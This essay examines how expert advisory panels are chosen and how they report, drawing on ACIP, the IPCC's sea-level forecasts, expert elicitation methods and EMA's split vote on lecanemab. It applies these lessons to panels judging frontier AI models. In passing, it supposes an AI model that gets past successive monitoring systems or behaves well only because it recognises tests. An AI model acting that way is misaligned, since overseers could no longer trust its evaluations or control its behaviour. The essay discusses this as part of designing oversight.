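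The new committee soon departed from established advice. In June 2025 it voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, to recommend only flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal. In December it voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that all babies get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative for the virus. The committee had recommended vaccinating all infants since 1991. Some new members dissented strongly, but Kennedy's choice of members had put their side in the minority. In January 2026 the health department cut the list of vaccines it recommended for all children without asking the committee to vote.

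The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued the department, arguing that it had broken the law on how agencies make decisions, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving and halted the new childhood schedule. The department appealed. When it asked for a faster hearing in June, the medical groups accused it of stalling the case for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

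The lawsuit stopped the new committee nine months after the dismissals, but by November the country still had no working one. At the hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer said that ACIP could not meet because the courts might block any new appointments too (Raymond (2026), *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one of the appeal judges could not tell what authority the order was based on. In November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) was still describing the consequences for vaccine policy.

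### How choosing members can decide a vote

An official can get the desired vote by choosing who sits on the panel, without bribing or pressuring anyone. Suppose 20% of the qualified experts in a large field would vote yes. A panel of eleven chosen at random would have a yes majority only about 1% of the time. An official who knows the experts' opinions can guarantee that majority by appointing six supporters. Appointing four supporters and filling the other seats at random raises the probability to about 42%.

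The record of such a panel could fail to show that most of the field disagreed with the result, because the people who would have said so were not on the panel. This could happen even if every member were honest, qualified and free of financial ties, and even if they voted simultaneously on a perfectly worded question and published a minority opinion.

Fixed terms that end in different years slow this down. If members serve four years, a new official fills about three of eleven seats in the first year. In the example, appointing three supporters gives a 20% chance of a majority for yes, and the official needs a little over two years to fill the six seats that guarantee one. Elected governments can still change a panel's membership, but they can't do so right before a vote they care about. The drawback is that a new government must work for a while with members its predecessor chose, as Kennedy's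 department complained.

Fixed terms offer little protection if officials can end them early. Under US government-wide rules, whoever appointed a committee member can remove them at will unless a law or the committee's founding document says otherwise. The FDA's stricter regulations allow removal for good cause, which includes a demonstrated bias that prevents objective advice. If the health secretary had needed good cause to remove each ACIP member, then at the 5% conflict rate he might have had a case against about one of the 17. Bias is easier to allege than a financial conflict, however, so someone other than the official seeking the removal should judge the evidence.

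None of this prevents temporary appointments from swaying a panel's vote. The committee that judged the Replimune and Capricor treatments had only four standing members, so the FDA's choice of temporary members could easily have decided either vote. A panel could limit the number of temporary votes or let temporary specialists advise without voting. It could also publish their names well before the meeting.

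Outside nomination gives officials less control over who is chosen. The FDA usually invites public nominations, but its staff choose among the nominees, and the commissioner or health secretary can also appoint members directly. A stronger rule would require all of them to choose from a list drawn up by scientific bodies. Those bodies may have interests of their own. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to members whose advocacy groups receive money from drug companies. Using several nominating bodies with different funders would reduce the risk that one industry controls the list.

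### Who can judge a frontier AI model

Independent experts on the most advanced AI models are probably harder to find than independent experts on most drugs. A cardiologist can learn about heart disease by treating patients in an ordinary hospital, but much of the knowledge about how developers train, test and monitor their most capable models exists only inside a few companies. People who leave those companies may still own shares, and their exit agreements may discourage them from speaking freely. In May 2024 Vox reported that former OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

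Academics may depend on a developer for research grants, computing credits or access to models, and outside evaluators such as METR need companies' cooperation to do their work. Other candidates are publicly known for arguing that AI is very dangerous or that the danger is exaggerated, or have funders committed to one of these views. Excluding all of these people would leave few who could recognise a misleading safety test, while excluding only some of them could determine the panel's verdict in advance.

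The drug studies suggest that panels should be strictest about exclusive ties to the developer under review. Someone who owns shares in that developer or sits on its advisory board should not vote on its model. Ties to several developers may be less harmful when the panel judges one company's product, but they do not offset each other when the panel sets a safety standard for the whole industry, since every developer might gain from a lenient one.

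An expert whose conflict of interest bars them from voting can still explain the evidence and answer questions. The FDA's industry representatives have a similar role, although in April 2025 the agency announced that it would remove them wherever the law allowed. Panels could also bar members from accepting money from the developer for a year or two after the vote, since disclosure forms completed before the vote can't capture later payments.

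The panel could publish each remaining voter's ties beside their vote and report the result with and without the voters who have ties. If the two results agree, critics cannot dismiss the verdict merely by pointing to those ties. If they differ, the decision-maker should ask both groups for their reasons before acting on either result, because the members with ties may have understood something the others missed.

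## Sea-level forecasts: a consensus report against separately recorded estimates

A panel's report can leave out the danger that most worries some of its members, even if every member is honest and free of financial ties. This can happen when members have to agree on a single text but cannot agree how large the danger is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reviews climate research for governments, had this problem with its 2007 forecast of sea-level rise.

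The IPCC publishes consensus reports. Teams of scientists write the chapters, and scientists and government representatives then agree on a summary line by line (Hulme, *Scientific Consensus-seeking*). A table in the IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* projected that sea level would be 0.18 to 0.59 metres higher by the 2090s than in 1980–1999, across six scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. According to the column heading, this range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

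Ice sheets lose ice when it melts and when glaciers carry it into the sea. Some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up, and nobody knew how their speed would change next. The sea-level chapter of the full report describes three possibilities (IPCC (2007)). The speed-up might fade, which would lower the forecast by about 2 centimetres. It might continue unchanged, which is what the table assumed. Or it might grow as the planet warmed, which would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper end of the forecast. According to the chapter, the likelihood of each possibility could not be assessed.

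They calculated the third possibility, which came to as much as 17 centimetres in the highest-emissions scenario, but did not add it to the total. Adding it would have raised the top of the range from 0.59 metres to about 0.76. Even 0.76 metres would not have been an upper limit, since the summary states that larger values "cannot be excluded".

### Why the authors gave no estimate

In its 2001 report, the IPCC called a major loss of Antarctic ice this century very unlikely. The following year the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating sheet on the Antarctic coast, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it accelerated. Existing models could reproduce neither event. Yet the 2007 report gave a narrower sea-level range than the 2001 report, with a lower upper end. The 2007 report attributed this mainly to a different treatment of uncertainty, and said the 2001 ranges would have been similar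 under the new method. That may be right, but someone who compared only the two tables would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, when scientists were in fact discovering that their models lacked something important.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, blamed the IPCC's emphasis on agreement. They argued that it draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then focus on the published numbers and overlook more extreme possibilities. In passages that Grist reprinted, they pointed out that the West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, and that the IPCC could have asked experts for estimates when the models failed. They also cited forecasts of ozone loss made before 1985. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions, and almost no model included them, but these reactions turned out to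 explain the hole over Antarctica.

Five scientists, including the climate scientist Susan Solomon, objected in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008). They called several of these statements misleading and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that "numbers are powerful" and that readers often ignore qualifications. They wrote that people frequently cited 59 centimetres as the maximum without any qualification.

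Both sides described the same document accurately, since the warning was in the column heading and the text, and the number was in the table. But the claim that a drive for consensus caused the omission is weaker than it first looked. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on interviews with people involved and on the IPCC's documents. According to extracts published in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), none of the interviewees ever mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The IPCC authors themselves saw the new observations as the main reason for the omission. A new writing team and reorganised chapters made those observations harder to deal with.

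The consensus format did not require the omission either. For climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, the same report showed the full spread of conflicting estimates with their probabilities. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the ice-sheet authors could likewise have published the range of possible numbers and stated that they disagreed about it, but accept that they may have been right not to force an agreement. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) reports that some people at the time called the refusal to give a likely range "courageous".

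The authors had good reason to refuse to state a probability. But they were wrong to print a total that left out one of the three possibilities, because planners need a number and will use the one they are given.

### The 2013 warning and the 2021 curve

The IPCC's next report, in 2013, shows how easily readers can miss a warning. It gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise, meaning that the true value had about a 66% chance of falling within it, and added that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by up to several tenths of a metre more. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used these numbers without an IPCC author on the team. Four of the five teams thought the chance was 90%, and none read the range as intended. Four teams did consider extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as the reason. Five assessments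 are a small sample, and these teams clearly knew about the danger from other sources, but a reader who relied on the IPCC alone might not have known about it.

In 2021 the IPCC included the disagreement in its summary. It gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and added in the same paragraph that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" because scientists do not understand the ice sheets well enough. The summary's chart shows this second possibility as a dashed curve above the likely range, so people who reuse the chart also include the warning.

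To produce the two results, the authors sorted their methods by how much they trusted them. Each method of estimating ice loss gave its own probability distribution for sea level. For the likely range, they used two projects that each combined many ice-sheet models. They took the lower of the two 17th percentiles as the bottom of the range and the higher of the two 83rd percentiles as the top, rather than averaging the distributions, so the range widens whenever the methods disagree. For the dashed curve, they added two methods that they trusted less, a model in which tall ice cliffs at the coast collapse and a set of estimates collected from individual experts.

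The IPCC calls the dashed curve a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline. This label could mislead because the IPCC's definition covers both outcomes whose probability is low and outcomes whose probability is "not well known". Kopp and colleagues explain that the second meaning is the relevant one for the ice sheets. An official who reads "low-likelihood" as an estimate would be more reassured than the IPCC intended. An AI panel should use separate labels for dangers it considers unlikely and dangers whose probability it cannot estimate.

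Reporting the two cases separately lets the people accountable for the risk choose how much to accept. California already took this approach in its 2018 guidance, which recommended an ordinary high estimate for projects that could tolerate some flooding and an extreme scenario, based on a rise of 2.5 metres by 2100, for those that could not. It is too early to know whether the 2021 format leads to better plans. Kopp and colleagues, who have all worked on IPCC reports, call that a question for further study.

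### The case for a single text

Consensus reports have advantages. Hulme describes a widespread expectation that trained people should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, so disagreement looks like bias or insufficient effort. A government that wants to do something expensive can cite a consensus report as the judgement of a whole field. Forty separate opinions would be harder to use, because opponents would quote whichever suited them.

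A single text is also easier to use, and writing it protects readers from outliers, because anyone who wants a claim included has to defend it to colleagues who know the subject. If a panel on AI safety instead published its nine members' separate estimates, a developer could quote the lowest and a campaigner the highest, without mentioning that the other eight members thought the figure absurd.

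Experts do not always draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Hulme cites an experiment in which similarly qualified groups analysed identical data and reached quite different results. A report that claims to speak with one voice is also easier to discredit, because critics can treat any dissenting scientist as proof that the claim is false. People accept majority decisions from courts and parliaments without assuming that everyone agreed. The IPCC's rules allow formal minority reports on its summaries, but members rarely submit them.

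Consensus works well where several kinds of evidence point to the same answer, as they do on whether humans are warming the planet. It works less well for rare, severe outcomes, because the evidence about them is usually thin. If a panel reports only what every member accepts, it will leave these outcomes out first, and its report will be more reassuring than many of its members would be on their own.

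Recording estimates separately would not remove every kind of caution. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and scepticism. A scientist who plays down an alarming possibility in a joint report may do the same when answering alone. Oppenheimer co-authored this paper, the 2007 critique, the interview study and the 2023 review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent works would be.

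### Asking 22 experts separately

The expert estimates used for the dashed curve came from a structured elicitation, a procedure that collects each expert's numerical estimate separately and combines the estimates by a stated rule. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues held two workshops in 2018, one in the United States and one in Britain. Each lasted two days, and 22 experts took part in total.

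The organisers asked separately about snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The experts answered for four dates between 2050 and 2300, under warming of either 2°C or 5°C. They gave three numbers for each quantity, as shown on the question sheet reproduced in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. The middle number is the expert's median, and the expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number and a 5% chance that it is above the highest.

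They also asked how the parts were connected, such as how likely melting was to be extremely high if the flow of ice from Greenland was extremely high. If the two were unrelated, the probability would be 5%. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by about 15%. A panel on AI would need to ask a similar question about safeguards, because a model that gets past one monitoring system may be more likely to get past the next.

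| Ice-sheet contribution to sea level by 2100 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Warming of 2°C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| Warming of 5°C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

After adding the other causes of sea-level rise, Bamber and colleagues estimated at least a 5% chance that the total rise would exceed 2 metres with 5°C of warming. For a similar amount of warming, the 2013 IPCC report had put the likely contribution of the ice sheets at 6 to 35 centimetres. The experts' uncertainty had also grown since an earlier elicitation, because they had learned about more ways ice sheets might collapse.

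Nobody can check these numbers until 2100, and Bamber and colleagues warn that elicitation cannot replace research on how ice sheets behave. Elicitation does let planners see how uncertain the experts are, which the 2007 table did not. But a combined range can be wide either because every expert is unsure or because half are confident that the ice will hold and half are confident that it will not. Similarly, the average estimate of a risk is 10% whether ten experts all say 10% or five say 1% and five say 19%. Readers can distinguish these cases only by seeing the individual answers, so a panel should publish them with the combined result.

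### How Cooke's method weights the experts

Bamber and colleagues weighted the 22 experts unequally, using a method that co-author Roger Cooke had developed for deciding how much weight each expert deserves. Resources, the magazine of a research institute where Cooke works, describes the method as treating experts as "testable statistical hypotheses".

The organisers first ask each expert seed questions from the expert's own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives the same three types of estimate, a low, a median and a high. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low estimate, 45% between the low and the median, 45% between the median and the high, and 5% above the high.

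The organisers then compare these expected shares, *p*, with the shares *s* that they observe. The gap between them is

*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

summed over the four intervals. With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*. Roughly speaking, it is the probability that an expert who judges uncertainty perfectly would do this badly by bad luck. The table shows some scores for 20 seed questions, if the misses fall equally on both sides and the other answers split evenly around the median.

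| True answers outside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 |

An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so a few well-calibrated experts often get most of the weight.

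Bamber and colleagues report that performance weighting generally beats equal weighting on both accuracy and informativeness. That comparison is biased toward performance weighting if it uses the same questions that set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, therefore took 33 studies, set the weights with some of the seed questions in each, and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better overall than equal weights in 26 of the studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less statistically accurate. This is a serious drawback for a panel worried about rare disasters, because a range that is too narrow is likely to miss them.

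Outside researchers have also questioned how the earlier ice-sheet elicitation combined its answers. De Vries and van de Wal proposed a different method, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

Another difficulty is that the seed questions must resemble the real one. Someone who estimates last year's ice loss well may have no insight into the collapse of an ice sheet, which nobody has observed. The method can also reduce the influence of a narrow specialist who is bad at stating uncertainty. If the only biologist on an AI panel misses too many seed questions about software, the panel could give no weight to the one member who understands how the model might help someone make a virus.

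### Delphi and IDEA

Cooke's method is mainly a way to find the best forecasters. Two other procedures are meant to improve everyone's forecasts by letting experts learn from each other without simply following the most senior person.

The older method, Delphi, dates from research at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Each expert sends an estimate, often with reasons, to a coordinator, who returns a summary that shows the spread of answers and the arguments but no names. The experts revise their estimates in private, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much or a fixed number of rounds is over. The result is usually the median or average of the last round. Because the experts don't know who said what, they can change their minds without embarrassment.

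IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a conversation among the experts. They first study the question and privately record a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. For quantities, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the group discusses why they differ, what the evidence is and whether everyone understood the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. The group does not have to agree. The first round also guards against herding, because members commit to a number before they hear anyone else's.

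Both procedures seem to help. In a 1999 review of experiments, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists judging an unfamiliar danger.

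*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) reports a more realistic test. In eight groups, 76 people predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later checked the answers. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individual members, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly by clearing up misunderstandings about the wording. But researchers could measure all 14 outcomes soon afterwards. No experiment has shown that either procedure gives accurate probabilities for disasters that have never happened, because testing this would require many forecasts of such disasters, and some of the disasters would have to happen.

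In a Delphi process, experts who see that their estimates are far from the others' may move towards the middle because standing out is uncomfortable, even anonymously. The final round will then show more agreement than the evidence justifies. A panel that keeps the first-round estimates can see who moved and ask whether an argument persuaded them.

### Nine experts and a limit of 2%

Suppose nine experts estimate the probability that an AI model will contribute to a severe accident in the coming year. Eight say 1% and one says 30%. The regulator allows a release only if the risk is below 2%.

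The median is 1%, so the model passes. The average is (8 × 1% + 30%) / 9, or about 4.2%, so it fails. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer because it treats 1% and 0.1% as very different answers. It gives

[(1/99)⁸ × (30/70)]^(1/9) ≈ 0.0153,

which is a probability of about 1.5%, and the model passes again. The experts' opinions are the same each time, so whoever chooses the pooling rule decides whether the company can release its model. If the regulator chooses the rule after seeing the estimates, it can have whichever answer it likes.

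Each rule has a weakness. The median would still be 1% if the ninth expert had said 99%. With the average, one exaggerated estimate can stop a release. The geometric mean is too sensitive to very low estimates. If one of the eight lowers their estimate from 1% to one in a million, the average only falls from 4.2% to 4.1%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls by almost two-thirds, to a probability of about 0.5%.

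A regulator can learn more by asking how likely it is that the ninth expert is right. If that probability is *w*, and the other eight are right otherwise, the risk is

1% × (1 − *w*) + 30% × *w*.

This exceeds 2% when *w* is greater than 1/29, or about 3.4%. Taking the average amounts to assuming that *w* is 1/9, only because the panel has nine members. The regulator needs a better basis for *w* and can find one only in the expert's reasons.

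Perhaps the ninth expert misread the question and gave the risk over ten years. A 30% risk over a decade is about 3.5% a year. With that correction, the average falls to about 1.3%, and all three rules allow the release. Or perhaps the expert has noticed that the company tested its monitoring system on an earlier version of the model. Someone can check that in an afternoon. If it is true, the other eight may raise their own estimates, and the regulator will have learned very little from their original agreement at 1%.

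Sometimes the reason is harder to check. The ninth expert may believe that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests, while the other eight find this far-fetched. The regulator must then judge whether the idea has at least a 3.4% chance of being right, and the panel can help by saying what further test would make it more or less plausible. A consensus report would probably describe the risk as low and mention some remaining uncertainty, so its readers would not know that there was a test worth running.

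Panels on AI can already collect numbers like these. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

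The institute reported the specialists and the forecasters separately, so readers can see whether people who know more biology are more concerned. But its headline figures are medians, which would hardly have changed if a few specialists had said 30%. Anyone who uses these medians to set a safety limit should look at the individual answers and the reasons for the highest ones.

The institute also asked the specialists when models would match the virologists. The median specialist did not expect it before 2030, but tests indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. If the institute had asked only for the overall risk, most specialists would have based their answers on a false belief about what models could do, and nobody could have corrected those answers afterwards. Because it asked what the risk would be if models matched the virologists, readers could switch from 0.3%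 to 1.5% once they learned that a model had.

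## Published minority opinions at the European Medicines Agency

At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), members of the main drug committee who disagree with its conclusion must explain why in writing, and the agency publishes their reasons and names.

The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) assesses new drugs for the whole European Union. It gives its opinion to the European Commission, which decides whether to authorise the drug. Under EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), each of the 27 EU countries appoints one member, and the committee can add up to five more for their expertise. The chair has no vote, so a full committee has 32 votes. Norway and Iceland also send members, who cannot vote, but the committee records their positions separately.

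One member, the rapporteur, assesses the company's evidence, and a second member usually writes a critique or a separate assessment. The committee then tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, members vote, and a positive opinion needs more than half of all eligible votes, or at least 17 out of 32. If only 28 members vote and 16 of them support the drug, the opinion is negative even though 57% of the voters were in favour. The rule, which everyone knows before the vote, puts the burden of proof on the company.

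Dissenters must state their reasons clearly in writing, and the committee attaches this "divergent position" to its opinion. EU law similarly requires the agency's committee on gene and cell therapies to mention divergent positions, and the grounds for them, in its draft opinions (*Article 8 Evaluation procedure* (2020)).

### Seventeen votes to fifteen on lecanemab

Lecanemab, which the Japanese company Eisai sells as Leqembi, clears amyloid plaques from the brain. Aducanumab, which the FDA approved against its panel's advice, also clears these plaques. Eisai's main study included 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Over 18 months, their scores on an 18-point scale of impairment worsened by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 points with placebo, according to EMA (2024). Some patients on the drug had swelling or bleeding in the brain. In July 2024 the CHMP decided that the benefit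 was too small to justify this risk and recommended refusing authorisation.

Eisai asked for a re-examination. The same committee carries this out, but with new rapporteurs, and it may consider only the points the company raises and data that existed at the time of the first opinion. Eisai proposed excluding people with two copies of a gene called ApoE4, who had the highest risk of side effects. The remaining 1,521 participants had these results:

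| Result after 18 months | Lecanemab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening on the 18-point scale | 1.22 points | 1.75 points |
| Swelling in the brain | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Small bleeds in the brain | 12.9% | 6.8% |

On 14 November the committee recommended approval for this narrower group by 17 votes to 15. One fewer vote in favour would have made the opinion negative. EMA's *Minutes for the meeting on 11-14 November 2024* (2024) name 16 dissenters, including the committee's vice-chair, because Norway's non-voting member also disagreed. Just before the vote, the minutes include a stock sentence confirming that all issues previously identified "had been addressed", which a reader might have believed without the list of dissenters.

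The dissenters' joint statement, printed in EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024), accepts that patients urgently need a treatment. But because there was only one main trial, its results needed to be especially compelling, and the dissenters thought they were not. The difference of about half a point between the groups was small, and patients in both still got meaningfully worse. A separate advisory group of clinicians and patient representatives had also judged the effect too small to matter to patients.

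On safety, the dissenters pointed out that about 2% of patients in the narrower group had symptoms from swelling or bleeding, and that some had died. The majority required brain scans, central registration of every patient and a follow-up study. The dissenters replied that registration would help doctors choose the right patients but would not make the drug safer for them. They also expected more safety problems in ordinary clinics, where patients have more illnesses and doctors may miss scans.

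Both sides used the same trial data. The result can be described as a 30% slower decline or as half a point on an 18-point scale, and whether it justifies a small risk of death is partly a question of values. Whether ordinary clinics can manage the side effects is a prediction that later evidence can test. The Commission would not have known from the vote alone that the committee was split on both questions.

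Because sixteen people signed a single dissenting statement, readers cannot tell whether some of them would have accepted the risk if the benefit had been larger, or accepted the small benefit if nobody had died. The statement is also hard to find, because it starts on page 340 of a 342-page report. EMA's three-page explanation for the public gives the majority's reasons but mentions neither the close vote nor the dissent. EMA could add one sentence about both, with a link to the statement.

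### What happened after the vote

The Commission asked the CHMP whether newer safety information required any change to its opinion, and whether the wording of the safety measures was clear enough. In February 2025 the committee replied that its opinion did not need updating. This time its members agreed by consensus, according to a letter from the patient organisation Alzheimer Europe (2025).

The committee was answering a narrower question in February than in November, so the consensus does not show that the 15 opponents had changed their minds. A member who thought in November that the risks outweighed the benefits could still agree that the new information changed nothing. Anyone who quotes the consensus as support for the drug should also mention the earlier vote.

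National governments then voted on the Commission's draft decision. Approval needed a qualified majority of 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. They failed to reach one in March and again on appeal in April (Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025)). The official record, quoted in ADI's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025), lists both results as "no opinion". The decision went back to the Commission, which approved lecanemab for the narrower group (pharmaphorum's *After delay, Alzheimer's drug Leqembi gets green light in EU*).

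The minority opinion did not stop the drug. It may have made governments more hesitant, but they could have formed the same doubts from the rest of the assessment report.

National bodies that decide on funding have also been sceptical. Germany's institute for assessing medical benefit, IQWiG, found no added benefit in its first report on lecanemab (Gesund.at's *Zweifel an Zusatznutzen für Alzheimer-Antikörper Lecanemab* (2025)). In Britain, which is outside the EMA system, NICE advises the health service on what to pay for, and it had rejected lecanemab and a similar drug. Their makers were still negotiating after a fourth round of committee meetings (Marshall's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026)). These findings don't prove the dissenters right, because a drug can be safe enough to sell without being better than existing care or worth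 its price.

Later evidence on the drug is more favourable. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *Lecanemab bewährt sich im Versorgungsalltag* reports that the benefit in everyday care seems even larger than in trials, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben* (2026) reports that the drug's effect and safety may last for five years. The dissenters had warned that follow-up of treated patients alone would be hard to interpret, and this applies to any long-term result without an untreated comparison group. A routine safety review led to a change in the terms of authorisation (EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation* (2026)), but such changes are common for new drugs. Two years after the vote, it is still unclear which side was right.

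One drug is not enough to show what minority opinions usually achieve. There appears to be no published study of how often CHMP members write them or whether they affect what happens to a drug. Most CHMP opinions probably have no minority opinion attached. At the same November meeting, for example, the committee adopted several other positive opinions by consensus. Counting minority opinions would miss some disagreements, because EMA tells a company which way the committee is leaning before any formal vote, and a company that expects to lose can withdraw its application before then.

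Researchers could check whether drugs with a published dissent later have more safety problems than drugs without one. If so, dissent is a useful warning sign. But publishing it might still make no difference, since weak evidence can cause both the dissent and the later problems. To measure the effect of publication, researchers would need to compare similar panels that do and do not publish dissent, or one panel before and after it starts publishing.

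### When agreement is informative

One philosophical argument for publishing dissent is that it makes agreement more informative. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when there is a minority that the others cannot dismiss. On their view, a lack of unanimity is not in itself a reason to distrust a group of scientists.

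Suppose half of the products that reach a panel are safe. If members always sign a joint text, their agreement says nothing about the product. Now suppose members can dissent, and at least one does so for 60% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones. A product that passes without dissent is then safe with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%,

while a product with a published dissent is safe with probability

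0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 14%.

When no one on the panel dissents, that is now evidence of agreement, because members have a real chance to object. Similarly, a CHMP consensus is more reassuring because everyone can see that 16 members objected to lecanemab.

*Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023) adds that a majority report alone hides members' reasons, which may conflict even among those who voted the same way. It proposes publishing a minority report whenever the group cannot resolve a disagreement in the main text. The model is the US Supreme Court, where justices publish dissents and also separate opinions when they agree with the result for different reasons. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that an impressive dissent was the best way to make the majority's author refine and clarify a draft. A dissent can therefore improve a panel's report without changing any votes.

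Dang's examples suggest that panels can allow minority reports without the flood of reports or the division that some panels fear. Between 1977 and 2013, expert panels at the US National Institutes of Health produced more than 160 consensus reports on disputed medical questions. They could attach minority reports but did so only three times. The Many Smiles Collaboration brought together 21 laboratories, including supporters and critics of the idea that facial expressions influence emotions, and promised to publish any serious dissent with its results. Nobody needed the option, but the organisers wrote that having it made members more confident about taking part.

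These examples show that minority reports can stay rare, but not why. The medical panels may have agreed on nearly everything, or members may have thought writing a dissent was not worth the trouble. When no CHMP member writes a dissent, reluctance to write one is a less likely explanation, because everyone who votes against an opinion has to give written reasons.

### Dissent as material for doubt campaigns

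The main objection is that published dissent helps people who want to manufacture doubt. Tobacco companies spent decades exaggerating scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. If one member of an AI panel wrote that a danger was speculative, a developer trying to avoid safety rules could quote that member and ignore the rest of the panel. Dang cites research in which even modest scientific dissent reduced public support for environmental policy, and calls capture by special interests perhaps the most pressing objection to minority reports.

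Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann answered this concern in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014). They argue that attempts to hide dissent or discredit dissenters will also suppress legitimate criticism, because nobody has a reliable test for distinguishing it from other dissent. They also think that many policy disputes are about values, which a scientific consensus cannot settle. If so, silencing a few scientists would not resolve those disputes.

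Miller (2021), in *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, argues that a test for inappropriate dissent is possible. Miller calls dissent inappropriate if the process that produced it was politically illegitimate, if it unjustly distributes the risks of being wrong, or if it demands much more or much less evidence than the accepted range.

The lecanemab dissent seems to pass this test. The dissenters were official members who had declared their interests and read the same evidence as the majority. Their demand for especially strong results from a single trial was well within normal practice. A report that a tobacco company commissions to delay regulation would fail the first condition. But the test can be hard to apply to AI, where experts disagree about how much evidence of safety a developer should provide.

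A panel also cannot stop doubt campaigns from using dissent by leaving it out of its report. Members may talk to journalists later, who can then report that the panel hid a disagreement. A published opinion appears next to the majority's answer and the vote, so readers can see that ten members rejected the argument. Publication might still reduce support for the panel's advice, but that loss of support is sometimes reasonable. Someone deciding whether to take lecanemab has good reason to be less confident after learning that 15 of 32 experts voted against it.

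The objection is much stronger if an interest group has captured the panel. Dang accepts that minority reporting may not suit captured panels. An official who appoints two allies to an AI panel could use their signed dissent to discredit its work. The remedy has to come mainly from the appointment rules, because letting the majority suppress dissent that looks dangerous would be even more useful to an official who controlled the majority.

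### Named and unnamed dissent

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, publishes minority views without names. In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, a minority wanted suspended users to recognise their wrongdoing and promise to follow the rules before they could return. The Board did not disclose how many members held this view.

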